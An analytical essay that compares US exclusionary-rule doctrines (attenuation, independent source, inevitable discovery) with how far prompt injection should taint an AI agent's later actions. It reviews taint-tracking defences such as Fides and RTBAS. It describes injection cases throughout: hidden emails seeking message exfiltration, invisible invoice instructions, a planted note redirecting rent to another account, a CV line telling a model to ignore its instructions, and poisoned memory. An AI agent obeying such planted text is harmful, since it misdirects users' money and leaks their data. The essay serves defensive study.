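# How far contamination from an untrusted input should disqualify an AI agent's later actions

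## What does it mean for an agent to be contaminated, and what do courts have to do with it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, payments or a file system. It chooses each step based on the text it has read, and some of that text comes from strangers. Anyone who can get words into an email or web page that the agent will read can try to steer it by planting an instruction there, and some of these attempts succeed. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. After an agent reads a planted instruction and continues working, whoever runs it has to decide which of its later actions to distrust, since many of them may have nothing to do with the attack.

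American criminal courts have dealt with a similar question for about a century. When federal officers search an office illegally, a judge has to rule on the papers they took and also on whatever those papers led them to, such as a witness or a new charge. Judges use the doctrines of attenuation, independent source and inevitable discovery to limit how far the taint of the illegal search spreads. Each doctrine has a plausible counterpart in agent security, but this is only an analogy. No published work appears to apply all three doctrines to the monitoring of agents, and neither the judges nor the security researchers whose work the analogy draws on have endorsed it.

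### How an agent chooses its next step

The model reads a user's request and writes a tool call, such as a search of the inbox. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. The model then chooses again using the longer context, and this loop repeats until it writes an answer or a question without calling a tool.

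He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper that proposes a defence for agents, put this loop into symbols. Let $T_u$ be the user's task, $A_i$ the agent's action at step $i$, and $O_i$ whatever the tools returned at that step. The context at step $t$ and the choice of the next action are then

$$H_t = (T_u,\; A_{1:t-1},\; O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the model, treated as a probability distribution over possible actions. An action consists of some optional reasoning and a set of tool calls. A tool call is a function with its arguments: "make a payment", say, with an account number and an amount.

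In this scheme $H_t$ only grows. An email that enters at step 2 is still there at step 22, and so is any reasoning the model wrote about it at step 3. Some agents shorten a long history by summarising it, but the summary is also derived from the email.

An untrusted input is text that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered, which covers nearly everything in an inbox, honest or not. Exposure is the moment such text enters the context. Contamination is the influence the text then has on what the agent thinks, stores or does. In the notation above, the next action is contaminated if $\pi$ gives different odds than it would have without the text.

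The log records which email arrived at which step, so exposure is easy to establish, but contamination is much harder. An agent can read a planted instruction and act exactly as it would have anyway, and the log of that run may look much like the log of a run in which the instruction changed a close decision. He et al. point out that defenders mostly work with proprietary models whose internal states they cannot inspect. The agent's own explanation of why it acted isn't safe to rely on either, since a compromised model can produce a justification after the fact.

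### Why planted instructions work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a typical case in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker sends an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages to be sent to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden request. If the attack succeeds, the agent sends the messages to the attacker as though the user had ordered it. The attacker does not need to target a particular person, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

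Criminals have started to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, an email security company, found phishing emails written to manipulate human readers and AI assistants at once. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an email campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails posed as invoices for around $88,000 and went mostly to financial controllers. A person who opened one saw ordinary invoice fraud, but the email also contained an instruction for any agent that processed it, hidden in white one-pixel type and in a range of characters outside normal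 text.

The fraud itself is old. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* cites the Australian Cyber Security Centre on "business email compromise", in which criminals take over or imitate a supplier's or executive's email account to redirect payments or change bank details. Small businesses are frequent targets because they often approve payments based on an email, without checking independently, and an agent that pays bills from an inbox does the same.

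In some attacks, as He and colleagues explain, the attacker needs the agent to call a tool that the user's task doesn't require, as when a request for a summary ends in a money transfer. In others, the agent calls the same tools but with different arguments, so a payment the user wanted goes to the wrong account. Changed arguments are generally harder to defend against, because a defender can't remove the payment tool from an agent that has to make payments.

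Developers tell models to ignore instructions in other people's emails and train them to comply. This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 piece by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly built site runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part of a request is command and which is data. The database engine then cannot treat anything the attacker types into the data part as a command.

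A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. In David C's words, there is "only ever 'next token'", a token being a word or fragment of a word. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in theirs asking the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter's request and the candidate's line reach the model in the same form. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give such lines less weight, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate the two. Security engineers use "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because, on this view, the usual kind can be repaired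 but a language model always carries some risk. It may therefore be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even a clean separation of instructions from data would not be enough. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is a statement, not an instruction, but it may be false, and the agent often cannot check it. If the agent ignores every such statement, it will also ignore true ones and fail at legitimate work.

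To test existing filters, the two researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made a neutral remark. Two widely used injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The test is severe, but it illustrates the researchers' point that the email a filter inspects doesn't contain the information that would expose the false claim, which is what the user has actually authorised. Their automated attacker, using this kind of false context, succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against the same assistant.

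Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though with lower success rates. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks collected from public competitions. An attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. Gray Swan also ran an attacking program that it had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, with 200 attempts at each. This program succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 18 of 40 when Anthropic switched on additional probes that inspect incoming text. Anthropic fairly calls the set-up deliberately permissive, since a real attacker seldom knows the target system that well and repeated failures attract attention. Even at a 0.1% success rate, though, a mass mailing that reached a hundred thousand agents would compromise about a hundred of them. Some planted instructions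 will get through, and somebody will have to deal with what the agent did afterwards.

### The rent, the plumber and the planted note

Consider a small domestic case. A user types the landlord's account number, call it account A, and asks the agent to pay the rent and to book the plumber the letting agency recommends. The agent searches the inbox for the recommendation. The search returns the agency's genuine email, which names a plumber and gives an account for the deposit. It also returns a planted note, made up to look like a message from the landlord, which says that rent now goes to account B. Both texts enter the context at the same step, and from then on the agent is exposed. Five later actions are of interest:

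1. The agent pays the rent to account A.
2. The agent pays the plumber's deposit to the account given in the agency's genuine email.
3. The agent pays the rent to account B.
4. Twenty steps later, the agent sends a calendar invitation that has nothing to do with rent or plumbing.
5. A month later, in a new session, the agent pays the rent to account B, because its saved memory lists B as the landlord's account.

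They need not all come from one run, and each raises its own difficulty.

The user asked for the payment to account A and typed the number. But the agent made the payment after reading the note, which was still in its context. A monitor that treats every action after exposure as contaminated would block the rent payment.

The plumber's deposit is a harder case. The user never typed that account number; it came from an email that someone else wrote and that, as far as the agent can tell, could have been forged. But the user did send the agent to the agency for a recommendation. A paper by He and colleagues discusses how far a user can delegate a decision in this way. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit, the attacker only has to add an item, and the researchers' defence does not try to stop such cases. If the user asks the agent to write to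 Alice when a web page is in English and to Bob when it isn't, the page may determine which of the two gets the email but should not be able to add Carol. The user in the rent example let the agency choose the plumber but did not mention bank details.

The attacker wanted the agent to pay account B. The note is hard to recognize as an attack because it need only state where the rent goes, without giving a command, and landlords do sometimes change banks. A rule that stops the agent from ever acting on such a message also stops it from acting on an honest one.

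The worry with the calendar invitation is mostly about how far removed it is from the note. The note has no visible bearing on the invitation, but it is still in the agent's context, and nobody has shown that it played no part.

The payment a month later is the opposite case. The new session's context may not contain the planted note at all, only a short memory entry in the agent's own words, so a filter that searches the context for suspicious text finds nothing. Poisoned memory was one of four attacks on AI agents that separate teams of researchers published within ten days in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

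### Illegal searches and what grows from them

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures but does not say what should happen to evidence obtained through them. For a long time the victim's main recourse was to sue the officers for trespass. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weeks v. United States* (1914) changed that for federal cases. Police had entered Fremont Weeks's house without a warrant and taken papers from his room. They returned the same day with a US marshal, who also had no warrant and took letters from a drawer. The Court held that the trial court should have returned the letters when Weeks asked for them, because the constitutional protection would be "of no value" if the government could keep such letters and use them against him.

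The exclusionary rule grew from this. Under it, courts generally keep evidence out of a criminal trial if the government obtained it by violating the defendant's constitutional rights. Its main purpose in modern law is deterrence, since police have less reason to search illegally if they know a court will reject the evidence. Justia's *The Foundations of the Exclusionary Rule* quotes a 1960 decision that described the rule as "calculated to prevent, not to repair". Judges have also argued that a court should not make itself party to the violation. The deterrence rationale fits software agents poorly, because neither a court ruling nor a monitor's decision about an agent's payment is likely to discourage an anonymous attacker.

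Excluding evidence can do harm, because the evidence is often true and the defendant often guilty. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), repeated an earlier formula that suppression is a "last resort", appropriate only where its deterrent benefit outweighs the harm to society.

*Weeks* concerned the letters themselves. Six years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), the government tried to keep the benefit of an illegal seizure while giving the papers back. Federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father at home, and while they were in custody, other officials took every book and paper they could find at the company's office. A judge ordered the government to return the originals, but it had already photographed and copied the important ones and drawn up a new indictment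 from what it had learned. It then tried to get the same originals through the regular legal process, by subpoena. The company refused, and the trial court fined it $250 for contempt and ordered Frederick Silverthorne to jail until he complied.

Justice Holmes, writing for the majority, reversed. If the government could do this, the only effect of *Weeks* would be that "two steps are required instead of one", and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to reduce the Fourth Amendment to "a form of words". The government could not use evidence acquired in a forbidden way at all, either directly or through what it revealed. But Holmes added that the facts did not become "sacred and inaccessible", and the government could still prove them if it learned of them from an independent source.

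The photographs in *Silverthorne* are roughly like the agent's memory entry, and the seized papers are like the planted note. After the original has gone back to its owner or dropped out of the context, its content still has an effect through the copy, so a check that looks only for the original misses it. The parallel is weaker in one respect. Holmes stressed that the government had planned or at least approved the seizure, and that the case was not one of knowledge gained through "the wrongful act of a stranger", which is what a planted email is.

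The metaphor "fruit of the poisonous tree" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nardone v. United States* (1939). The violation was of a statute, the Communications Act of 1934, which the Court had read to bar evidence from federal wiretaps. The Court had already thrown out the defendants' first fraud convictions because prosecutors relied on intercepted calls. The government retried the defendants and convicted them again, but this time the trial judge would not let them ask how the prosecution had used the wiretaps. Justice Frankfurter held that they were entitled to ask, because banning the intercepted words but allowing every indirect use of them would invite more wiretapping. The accused must therefore have a chance to show that a substantial part of the case against them came from the illegal wiretaps.

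Frankfurter was just as concerned with limiting how far the taint spreads. He observed that a clever argument can find a causal connection between an illegal wiretap and almost any part of the government's proof, but that the connection may be "so attenuated as to dissipate the taint". Under his approach, the defendant first shows that the wiretap was illegal and then has an opportunity to show that the case grew out of it. The government may answer that its evidence had an independent origin. He did not want weak claims to delay the trial. An operator who tries to trace the effects of a planted note through an agent's log has the same practical problem, because almost everything after exposure is connected to the note somehow, and tracing takes time.

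Later courts turned these remarks into doctrines, which the U.S. Supreme Court set side by side in *Strieff*:

- **Independent source:** a court may admit evidence that officers in fact obtained by a route the violation did not affect.
- **Inevitable discovery:** a court may admit evidence that officers would have found lawfully even if the violation had never happened.
- **Attenuation:** a court may admit evidence whose link to the violation is remote, or which some intervening event has cut off from it.

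Independent source and inevitable discovery use the same baseline, the position the police would have been in if they had broken no rule. Smith (2022), in *Exceptions to the Exclusionary Rule*, quotes the Supreme Court's 1984 explanation that exclusion should leave the police in "the same, not a worse, position" they would have been in without the violation. In the rent example, the baseline is the run in which the planted note never arrived. The attacker should gain nothing from the note, and the user should not lose a rent payment that the agent would have made without it.

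### Blocking, reviewing and undoing

To "disqualify" an action can mean three things, which are often confused. A monitor can block the action before it happens. It can hold the action for review by the user or some further check. Or the operator can find out afterwards and try to undo it. Courts have versions of all three. A judge who suppresses a document keeps it from the jury, the inquiry that *Nardone* required is a review, and the reversal of Nardone's conviction undid a result the lower courts had reached.

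Blocking suits software because it needs no one's attention. Anthropic's coding product automatically uses probes to inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. The defence of He and colleagues also tests each tool call before it runs. A stricter approach, which David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, lowers the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then make no payment to either account B or account A. A mistaken block leaves work undone, and a late rent payment can harm a tenant.

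An unnecessary request for review does less harm than an unnecessary refusal. A message asking the user to confirm a new account number for the landlord takes a few seconds to answer, and the user may know whether the landlord has changed banks, which the agent cannot. So suspicion too weak to justify refusing a payment may still justify asking about it. But a user who has to confirm thirty calendar invitations will probably stop reading the requests before the one about account B appears.

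How easily an action can be undone depends on the action. The user can cancel a calendar invitation with little harm done. A bank transfer to a thief may be impossible to recover by the time anyone notices, which is a reason to focus on checking payments beforehand. Recovering the payment made from memory would still leave the entry for account B in place, so the following month's rent could go there too.

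## Why not treat everything the agent does after exposure as compromised?

The most cautious response to the rent example is to distrust everything the agent does after it searches the inbox. A monitor marks every later action as contaminated and either blocks the ones that could do harm, such as payments and outgoing emails, or holds them for the user. This rule would stop the payment to account B, but also the one to account A.

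The case for the rule is stronger than that result suggests. The model chooses each action from its whole context, so nobody can identify a part of it that handled only the user's request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through language models as an open problem. When a model reads several sources at once, a defender can currently only assume that the output carries all of their labels.

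Any looser rule needs a person or a program to judge which texts mattered, and an attacker can try to mislead that judge. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers beat a combination of two trained defences every time and got past twelve others about as easily. Under the strict rule, the mark on a payment depends only on whether the log shows that outside text entered the context earlier, and no wording in the email can change that.

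The strict rule goes further than *Nardone*, under which a connection could be too weak to count. It treats any action that came after the exposure as compromised.

### Labels that only get worse

The idea is about fifty years old. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model of secure information flow in which every piece of data carries a label and the labels form a lattice. A lattice is a set with an ordering, which here determines where data may flow, and with a way of combining any two labels into the least restrictive label that covers both. This combination is called the join and written $\sqcup$. If a program derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

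$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The smallest useful lattice for trust has two labels, $T$ for trusted and $U$ for untrusted, with $T \sqcup U = U$, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. A finer lattice labels each item with everyone who could have written it, and the join is the union of the two lists. The label on a summary of the user's request, the letting agency's email and the planted note would list the user, the agency and whoever sent the note.

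In the same decade, Kenneth Biba applied the idea to running programs in what became known as the low-water-mark policy. A program may read anything, but its trust level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and it may not write to anything above that level. An agent's trust level under this policy can only fall as it works, because its context only grows.

Current designs still work this way. When *APPA* (2026), a control system for agents, combines two streams of information, it gives the result the lower of their trust levels, $\min(t, t')$. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, joins the labels of everything a command reads. It also keeps a file's label after the command ends, so a later session that opens the file inherits the label. If the agent in the rent example kept its memory in such a file, the payment a month later would still count as contaminated. But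 *Flowsh* uses one label for a whole file, so the bad entry for the landlord would also cause every honest payee in the file to be treated as contaminated.

Labels work better in ordinary software, because the source code shows which values feed into which. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *RTBAS* that an agent has no such record because its dependencies are inside the model. In principle, every item in the history could affect the next tool call.

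### How Fides keeps untrusted text out of the context

Fides, a system that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, starts from the strict rule and then tries to prevent exposure. Its planner is the model that chooses the agent's actions.

1. Fides labels data as the tools read it. The user's message is trusted. An email's body is untrusted, though a field the mail system can authenticate may count as trusted.
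2. Fides keeps a running label for the planner's context, the join of everything in it. A tool call that the planner proposes inherits this label.
3. Before the call runs, ordinary software checks it against a policy. A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if its label is trusted.
4. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, for instance `#read_emails_0.body`. The context keeps its trusted label.
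5. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. Fides fills in the contents just before the call, and they keep their own label.
6. If the task requires someone to read the text, the planner can send it to a second, isolated model, whose answer goes into another variable.

The first three steps alone amount to the strict rule. The last three let the agent handle text without reading it. For example, the planner can send the user a summary of three emails without seeing the emails or the summary. An instruction in one of the emails could still make the isolated model return an empty summary, but it could not make the planner call a different tool.

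Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text says. If the user wants a calendar event only when an email asks for a meeting, the planner has to learn whether the email does. Fides can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may then allow the planner to act on that answer, since the attacker controls only one bit. The planner can also open a variable and read everything in it, but this taints the context, so the strict rule applies to later calls.

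In the rent example, the planner would see the user's account number and the names of some variables, so it could pay account A without reading the planted note. The plumber's deposit would need an account number from an untrusted email, so a policy that requires a trusted payee would block it, along with any payment to account B. Fides cannot distinguish the honest email from the forged one, but it restricts only the actions that use them.

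The designers show that taint tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if the same sequence of operations runs on two starting states that differ only in secret data, someone who sees only the public results should find no difference. The property does not cover the choice of sequence, so an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. The proof also treats the model as deterministic.

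A stronger property, noninterference, also covers that choice. The designers consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call that may write public data after a call that may have read secret data. Applied to trust instead of secrecy, this is close to the strict rule. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) nevertheless proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for every agent that its programming language can express. It also warns that guarantees ignoring control flow are weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are when a model reads English.

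The designers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals set in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software. They labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so every email body counted. With GPT-4o as the planner and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With the policy checks on, none did, whether the agent used variables or simply tainted its whole context. The two approaches differed in how much work the agent finished when nobody was attacking it:

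| Tasks completed, no attack (%) | No defence | Strict rule | Fides with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The strict rule did no harm in the travel tasks because the policy let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked nothing private. Fides did worse on these tasks mainly because GPT-4o handled the variables clumsily. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of them. Both models are old, and a newer one would probably narrow the gap further.

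A better model can't help when the policy forbids the task. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Fides blocks them by design. In another task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it sees a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which Fides had hidden. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading further. The policy check passed, although the agent had less evidence than a careful person would want.

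### What over-tainting costs

In over-tainting, which security researchers also call label creep, labels spread to actions the untrusted text did not affect. Suppose an agent reads a planted note at step 3 of a 40-step run. A rule that treats everything after exposure as compromised marks the remaining 37 steps. If the note affected two of them, the rule catches both, but only about 5% of its marks are correct.

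*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied Python programs that insert a value into a prompt and then use the model's output. It examined 353 pairs, each consisting of an inserted value and a dangerous operation, such as running code or a database command. Three reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the value could reach the operation in 110 of the pairs. A rule that treats every model output as tainted catches all 110 but raises 243 false alarms, so only 31.2% of its flags are correct. The paper's method raised that share to 72.5% but caught only 93.6% of the real cases.

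The same study gives the strict rule some support. In a larger set of 8,119 inserted values and outputs, the model completely ignored or blocked only 7% of the values. So the premise that a model's input affects its output was usually correct, at least for text that a programmer had chosen to put in the prompt. Most of the false alarms seem to have come from influence that never reached anything dangerous. An agent's context differs because it also contains a lot of text that no one selected for the current step.

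Dividing the work among several agents might limit how far the labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulator with no language model. Each simulated task was a set of tool calls, usually 20, some of which depended on others. Certain tools introduced a "high-sensitivity" label, and any agent that received labelled information kept the label from then on. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

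With five working agents and four labelled tool calls, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal network, where agents messaged each other directly and only when the task required it. Adding agents or giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents lowered the share. But more agents meant more connections to watch, and labels still spread in the ideal network. The researchers conclude that system design alone cannot prevent the loss, and that such systems need a safe way to remove labels.

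### Keeping only the labels that matter

*RTBAS* removes labels by working out which parts of the context the next step needs. Zhong and colleagues divide the context into regions, each with its own label. Before every step, a screener picks the regions on which the next action depends. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each piece of output draws on each piece of input. The system joins the labels of the chosen regions and blanks out every region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The agent then chooses its tool call using the remaining context, and the system asks the user about any call that breaks the policy.

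Because of the blanking, the screener can make mistakes without letting untrusted text get past the check. If it leaves out the planted note and everything else untrusted, the model never reads the note. If it includes the note by mistake, the call becomes untrusted and the user gets an unnecessary question. The system gives up a guarantee about the screening itself, because the screener has to read the untrusted text to judge it, and the text may affect its choice. Full noninterference would rule out that influence, but with only two trust levels the concession seems small, since the attacker could at most influence whether the agent sees all the untrusted text or none of it.

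On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, the system stopped every attack that broke the policy. In one case, a possible planted instruction got through because it was in text labelled as the user's own, and no labelling system can correct a wrong label. Under attack, the loss in completed tasks compared with an undefended agent was less than 1% with the language-model screener and 3% with the attention screener. This comparison makes the defence look somewhat better than it is, because the attacks also disrupt the undefended agent. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%, respectively.

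Slack tasks fared worst, with completion falling to 22% and 33%, because many of them involve reading a website and acting on it. The researchers skipped every suspicious call in these tests instead of asking a user, so completion might be higher in real use. The screening roughly doubled the running time.

The screeners' accuracy is less impressive than the security result. In a separate privacy test, the researchers checked how often each screener identified exactly which kinds of private data a tool call used. The language-model screener was right 70% of the time and the attention screener 57%, the same as a baseline that assumed every call used all the private data in the context.

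Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2025), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a related method. It looks for a smaller set of inputs from which the model can produce a comparable answer, generates the answer from those, and drops the labels of the rest. In more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, it assigned a more permissive label than their baseline, which asked a model to predict the label by introspection. Zhong and colleagues object that the method requires, by their estimate, 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. The final label correctly describes what the model read to produce its answer, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the system chose the smaller set, because that search also involves the untrusted inputs. The answer may also be slightly worse than one from the full context.

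NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, reads the log after the run is over and tries to establish which untrusted text reached which sensitive action. It first checks the action for traces of the text, such as a unique code that it added to the tool result, shared strings of characters, or similar meaning in different words. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call with the text replaced by neutral filler. Replay-based defences test this by running the agent again. NeuroTaint also saves labels alongside memory entries. In the rent example, account B's number would link the planted note to the payments, including the one made a month later. The calendar invitation contains nothing from the note, so the verdict would depend on the language model's judgment.

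Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the flows it missed involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly.

Fides was tested on the same benchmark by using it as a detector that flags any path from source to action. It found 108 of the real flows but also raised 106 false alarms, so about half its flags were wrong. Such a path is therefore weak evidence of a real flow. The test tells us little about Fides as a defence, though, because it was designed to block calls before they happen. NeuroTaint audits actions afterwards and doesn't try to prevent them. It may correctly trace the payment to account B only after the money has gone, and it would miss about one in fifteen real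 flows on this benchmark.

### How many approvals the strict rule saves

The AgentDojo results compare a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that is free to take any action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair. In practice, developers often make agents ask for approval before consequential actions. GitHub's coding assistant, for example, reads files freely but asks the user to approve other tool calls. A defence should therefore be judged by how many of those requests it makes unnecessary.

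They propose two measures. The first is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most $k$ approvals each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \tau_i \text{ completes task } i \text{ and } v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $\tau_i$ is the agent's sequence of tool calls on task $i$, and $v(\tau_i)$ is the number of those calls that need approval. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent finishes entirely on its own.

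The strict rule looks better by these measures than it did before. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average over the whole benchmark. The strict rule completed just as many tasks with 32.4 approvals, because actions taken before any exposure didn't require one, and Fides needed 18.8. The share of tasks completed without any approval was 24.3% for the agent that always asked, 35.5% under the strict rule and 50.1% with Fides. Some defences take further advantage of the period before exposure by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything.

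The researchers then built Prudentia, a version of Fides that gives the planner the policies and requires it to justify opening a variable. It reached 59.1%. Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, which is then treated as trusted. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. On a second benchmark, in which agents used simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. However, the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written.

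All these counts rest on the assumption that the user approves the right calls and stops the wrong ones. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge confirmation fatigue and leave the design of better requests to future work. Endorsement makes each answer more consequential. If the user in the rent example endorsed the whole inbox search to get the plumber paid, the planted note would become trusted too, and the policy would no longer stop a payment to account B.

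## Does contamination wear off with time and intervening steps?

Under the strict rule, an agent that has read a planted note stays suspect for the rest of its run. The doctrine of attenuation, under which taint can fade, suggests a milder rule, in which an operator would distrust the agent for some number of steps, or until a certain kind of event occurred, and then trust it again. This rule would also add little overhead. Whether it is safe depends on whether contamination in an agent fades and which events remove it.

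### How courts decide that taint has faded

*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) began when federal narcotics agents broke into James Wah Toy's laundry without a warrant or good grounds. Toy told them that a man named Johnny Yee was selling narcotics. Yee gave the agents heroin, and the investigation then led them to Wong Sun, whom they also arrested unlawfully. The Supreme Court excluded Toy's statements and the heroin from the case against Toy because the agents had got both directly from the break-in. It did not exclude Wong Sun's confession. A court had released him after his arrest, and he returned voluntarily several days later to make a statement, so the Court held that the link between the arrest and the statement had become too weak to justify excluding it.

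The Court asked whether the police had obtained the evidence by exploiting the violation or by means distinct enough to remove the taint. That differs from asking whether the evidence would have existed without the violation, since Wong Sun would hardly have gone in to confess if nobody had arrested him.

*Brown v. Illinois* (1975) concerned Richard Brown, whom Chicago police arrested over a killing without a warrant or probable cause. They read him the *Miranda* warnings, which tell suspects that they may stay silent and have a lawyer. Brown made an incriminating statement less than two hours after the arrest, and later made another to a prosecutor. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the warnings had broken the link between the illegal arrest and the statements. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because under that rule the police could arrest anyone illegally and still use the resulting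 statements as long as they read the warnings first. It told judges to look at the facts of each case, especially the time that had passed, any intervening circumstances, and the purpose and flagrancy of the misconduct. Nothing important had happened between Brown's arrest and his first statement, and the second grew out of the first, so the Court ruled both inadmissible.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied these factors in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) to a search made minutes after an illegal stop. After an anonymous tip about drug activity at a house, Detective Douglas Fackrell watched it on and off for about a week. He saw Edward Strieff leave the house and stopped him nearby without the reasonable suspicion that the law requires. A dispatcher found that Strieff had an outstanding arrest warrant for a traffic violation. Fackrell arrested him on the warrant, searched him and found methamphetamine.

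The U.S. Supreme Court admitted the drugs by five votes to three. The timing favored Strieff, because earlier decisions required "substantial time" to pass. But the majority gave more weight to the warrant, which predated the investigation and was unrelated to the stop. Once Fackrell learned of it, he had a duty to arrest Strieff. The majority also considered Fackrell's misconduct negligent at most, the result of two good-faith mistakes.

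The majority rejected the Utah Supreme Court's view that only a voluntary act by the defendant, such as a confession, could break the chain. That makes the doctrine easier to apply to agents, where the intervening event will often be a step in a program.

### Should a foreseeable event count?

Three justices of the U.S. Supreme Court dissented in *Strieff*. Justice Sotomayor argued that the warrant was not an intervening event. Fackrell stopped Strieff to look for evidence and ran the warrant check immediately, so in her view the check was part of the illegal stop. She added that the result could not have surprised him, since Utah's database listed more than 180,000 misdemeanor warrants. She also argued that the stop was not an isolated lapse, because federal and state databases held over 7.8 million outstanding warrants and officers in some cities routinely stopped people just to check for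 one.

In a separate dissent, Justice Kagan applied a test from accident law: an event counts as intervening only if it was unforeseeable, so a predictable result of an earlier step doesn't qualify. The local police normally checked for warrants during a stop, so finding one was a foreseeable result of stopping Strieff. The majority replied that officers who stopped people in bulk would face civil lawsuits, and that a court could consider such a practice under the third factor.

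The dissenters' argument seems the better guide for agents, although no court has applied it to software. An attacker who plants a note can expect the agent to summarise a long history, save some facts to memory, finish one task and start another, and can word the note to survive these steps. If such routine steps broke the chain, the attacker would only have to wait. A user's phone call to the landlord to check account B is different, because the attacker does not control what the landlord says.

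The purpose and flagrancy factor is poorly suited to AI agents. It exists because exclusion is meant to deter misconduct, and deliberate misconduct most needs deterring. A planted instruction is always deliberate, so this factor would always count against an agent that had read one. An honest email with an out-of-date account number would count as innocent, yet it could also send the rent to the wrong account. The operator often cannot tell which one the agent has read.

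### Waiting for contamination to fade

Time mattered in *Wong Sun* because a released suspect can calm down, talk to a lawyer and reconsider over a few days. A language model's weights stay the same from step to step, and the planted note usually stays in its context. Later text could still draw the model's attention away from the note, so only experiments can settle whether the note's influence fades.

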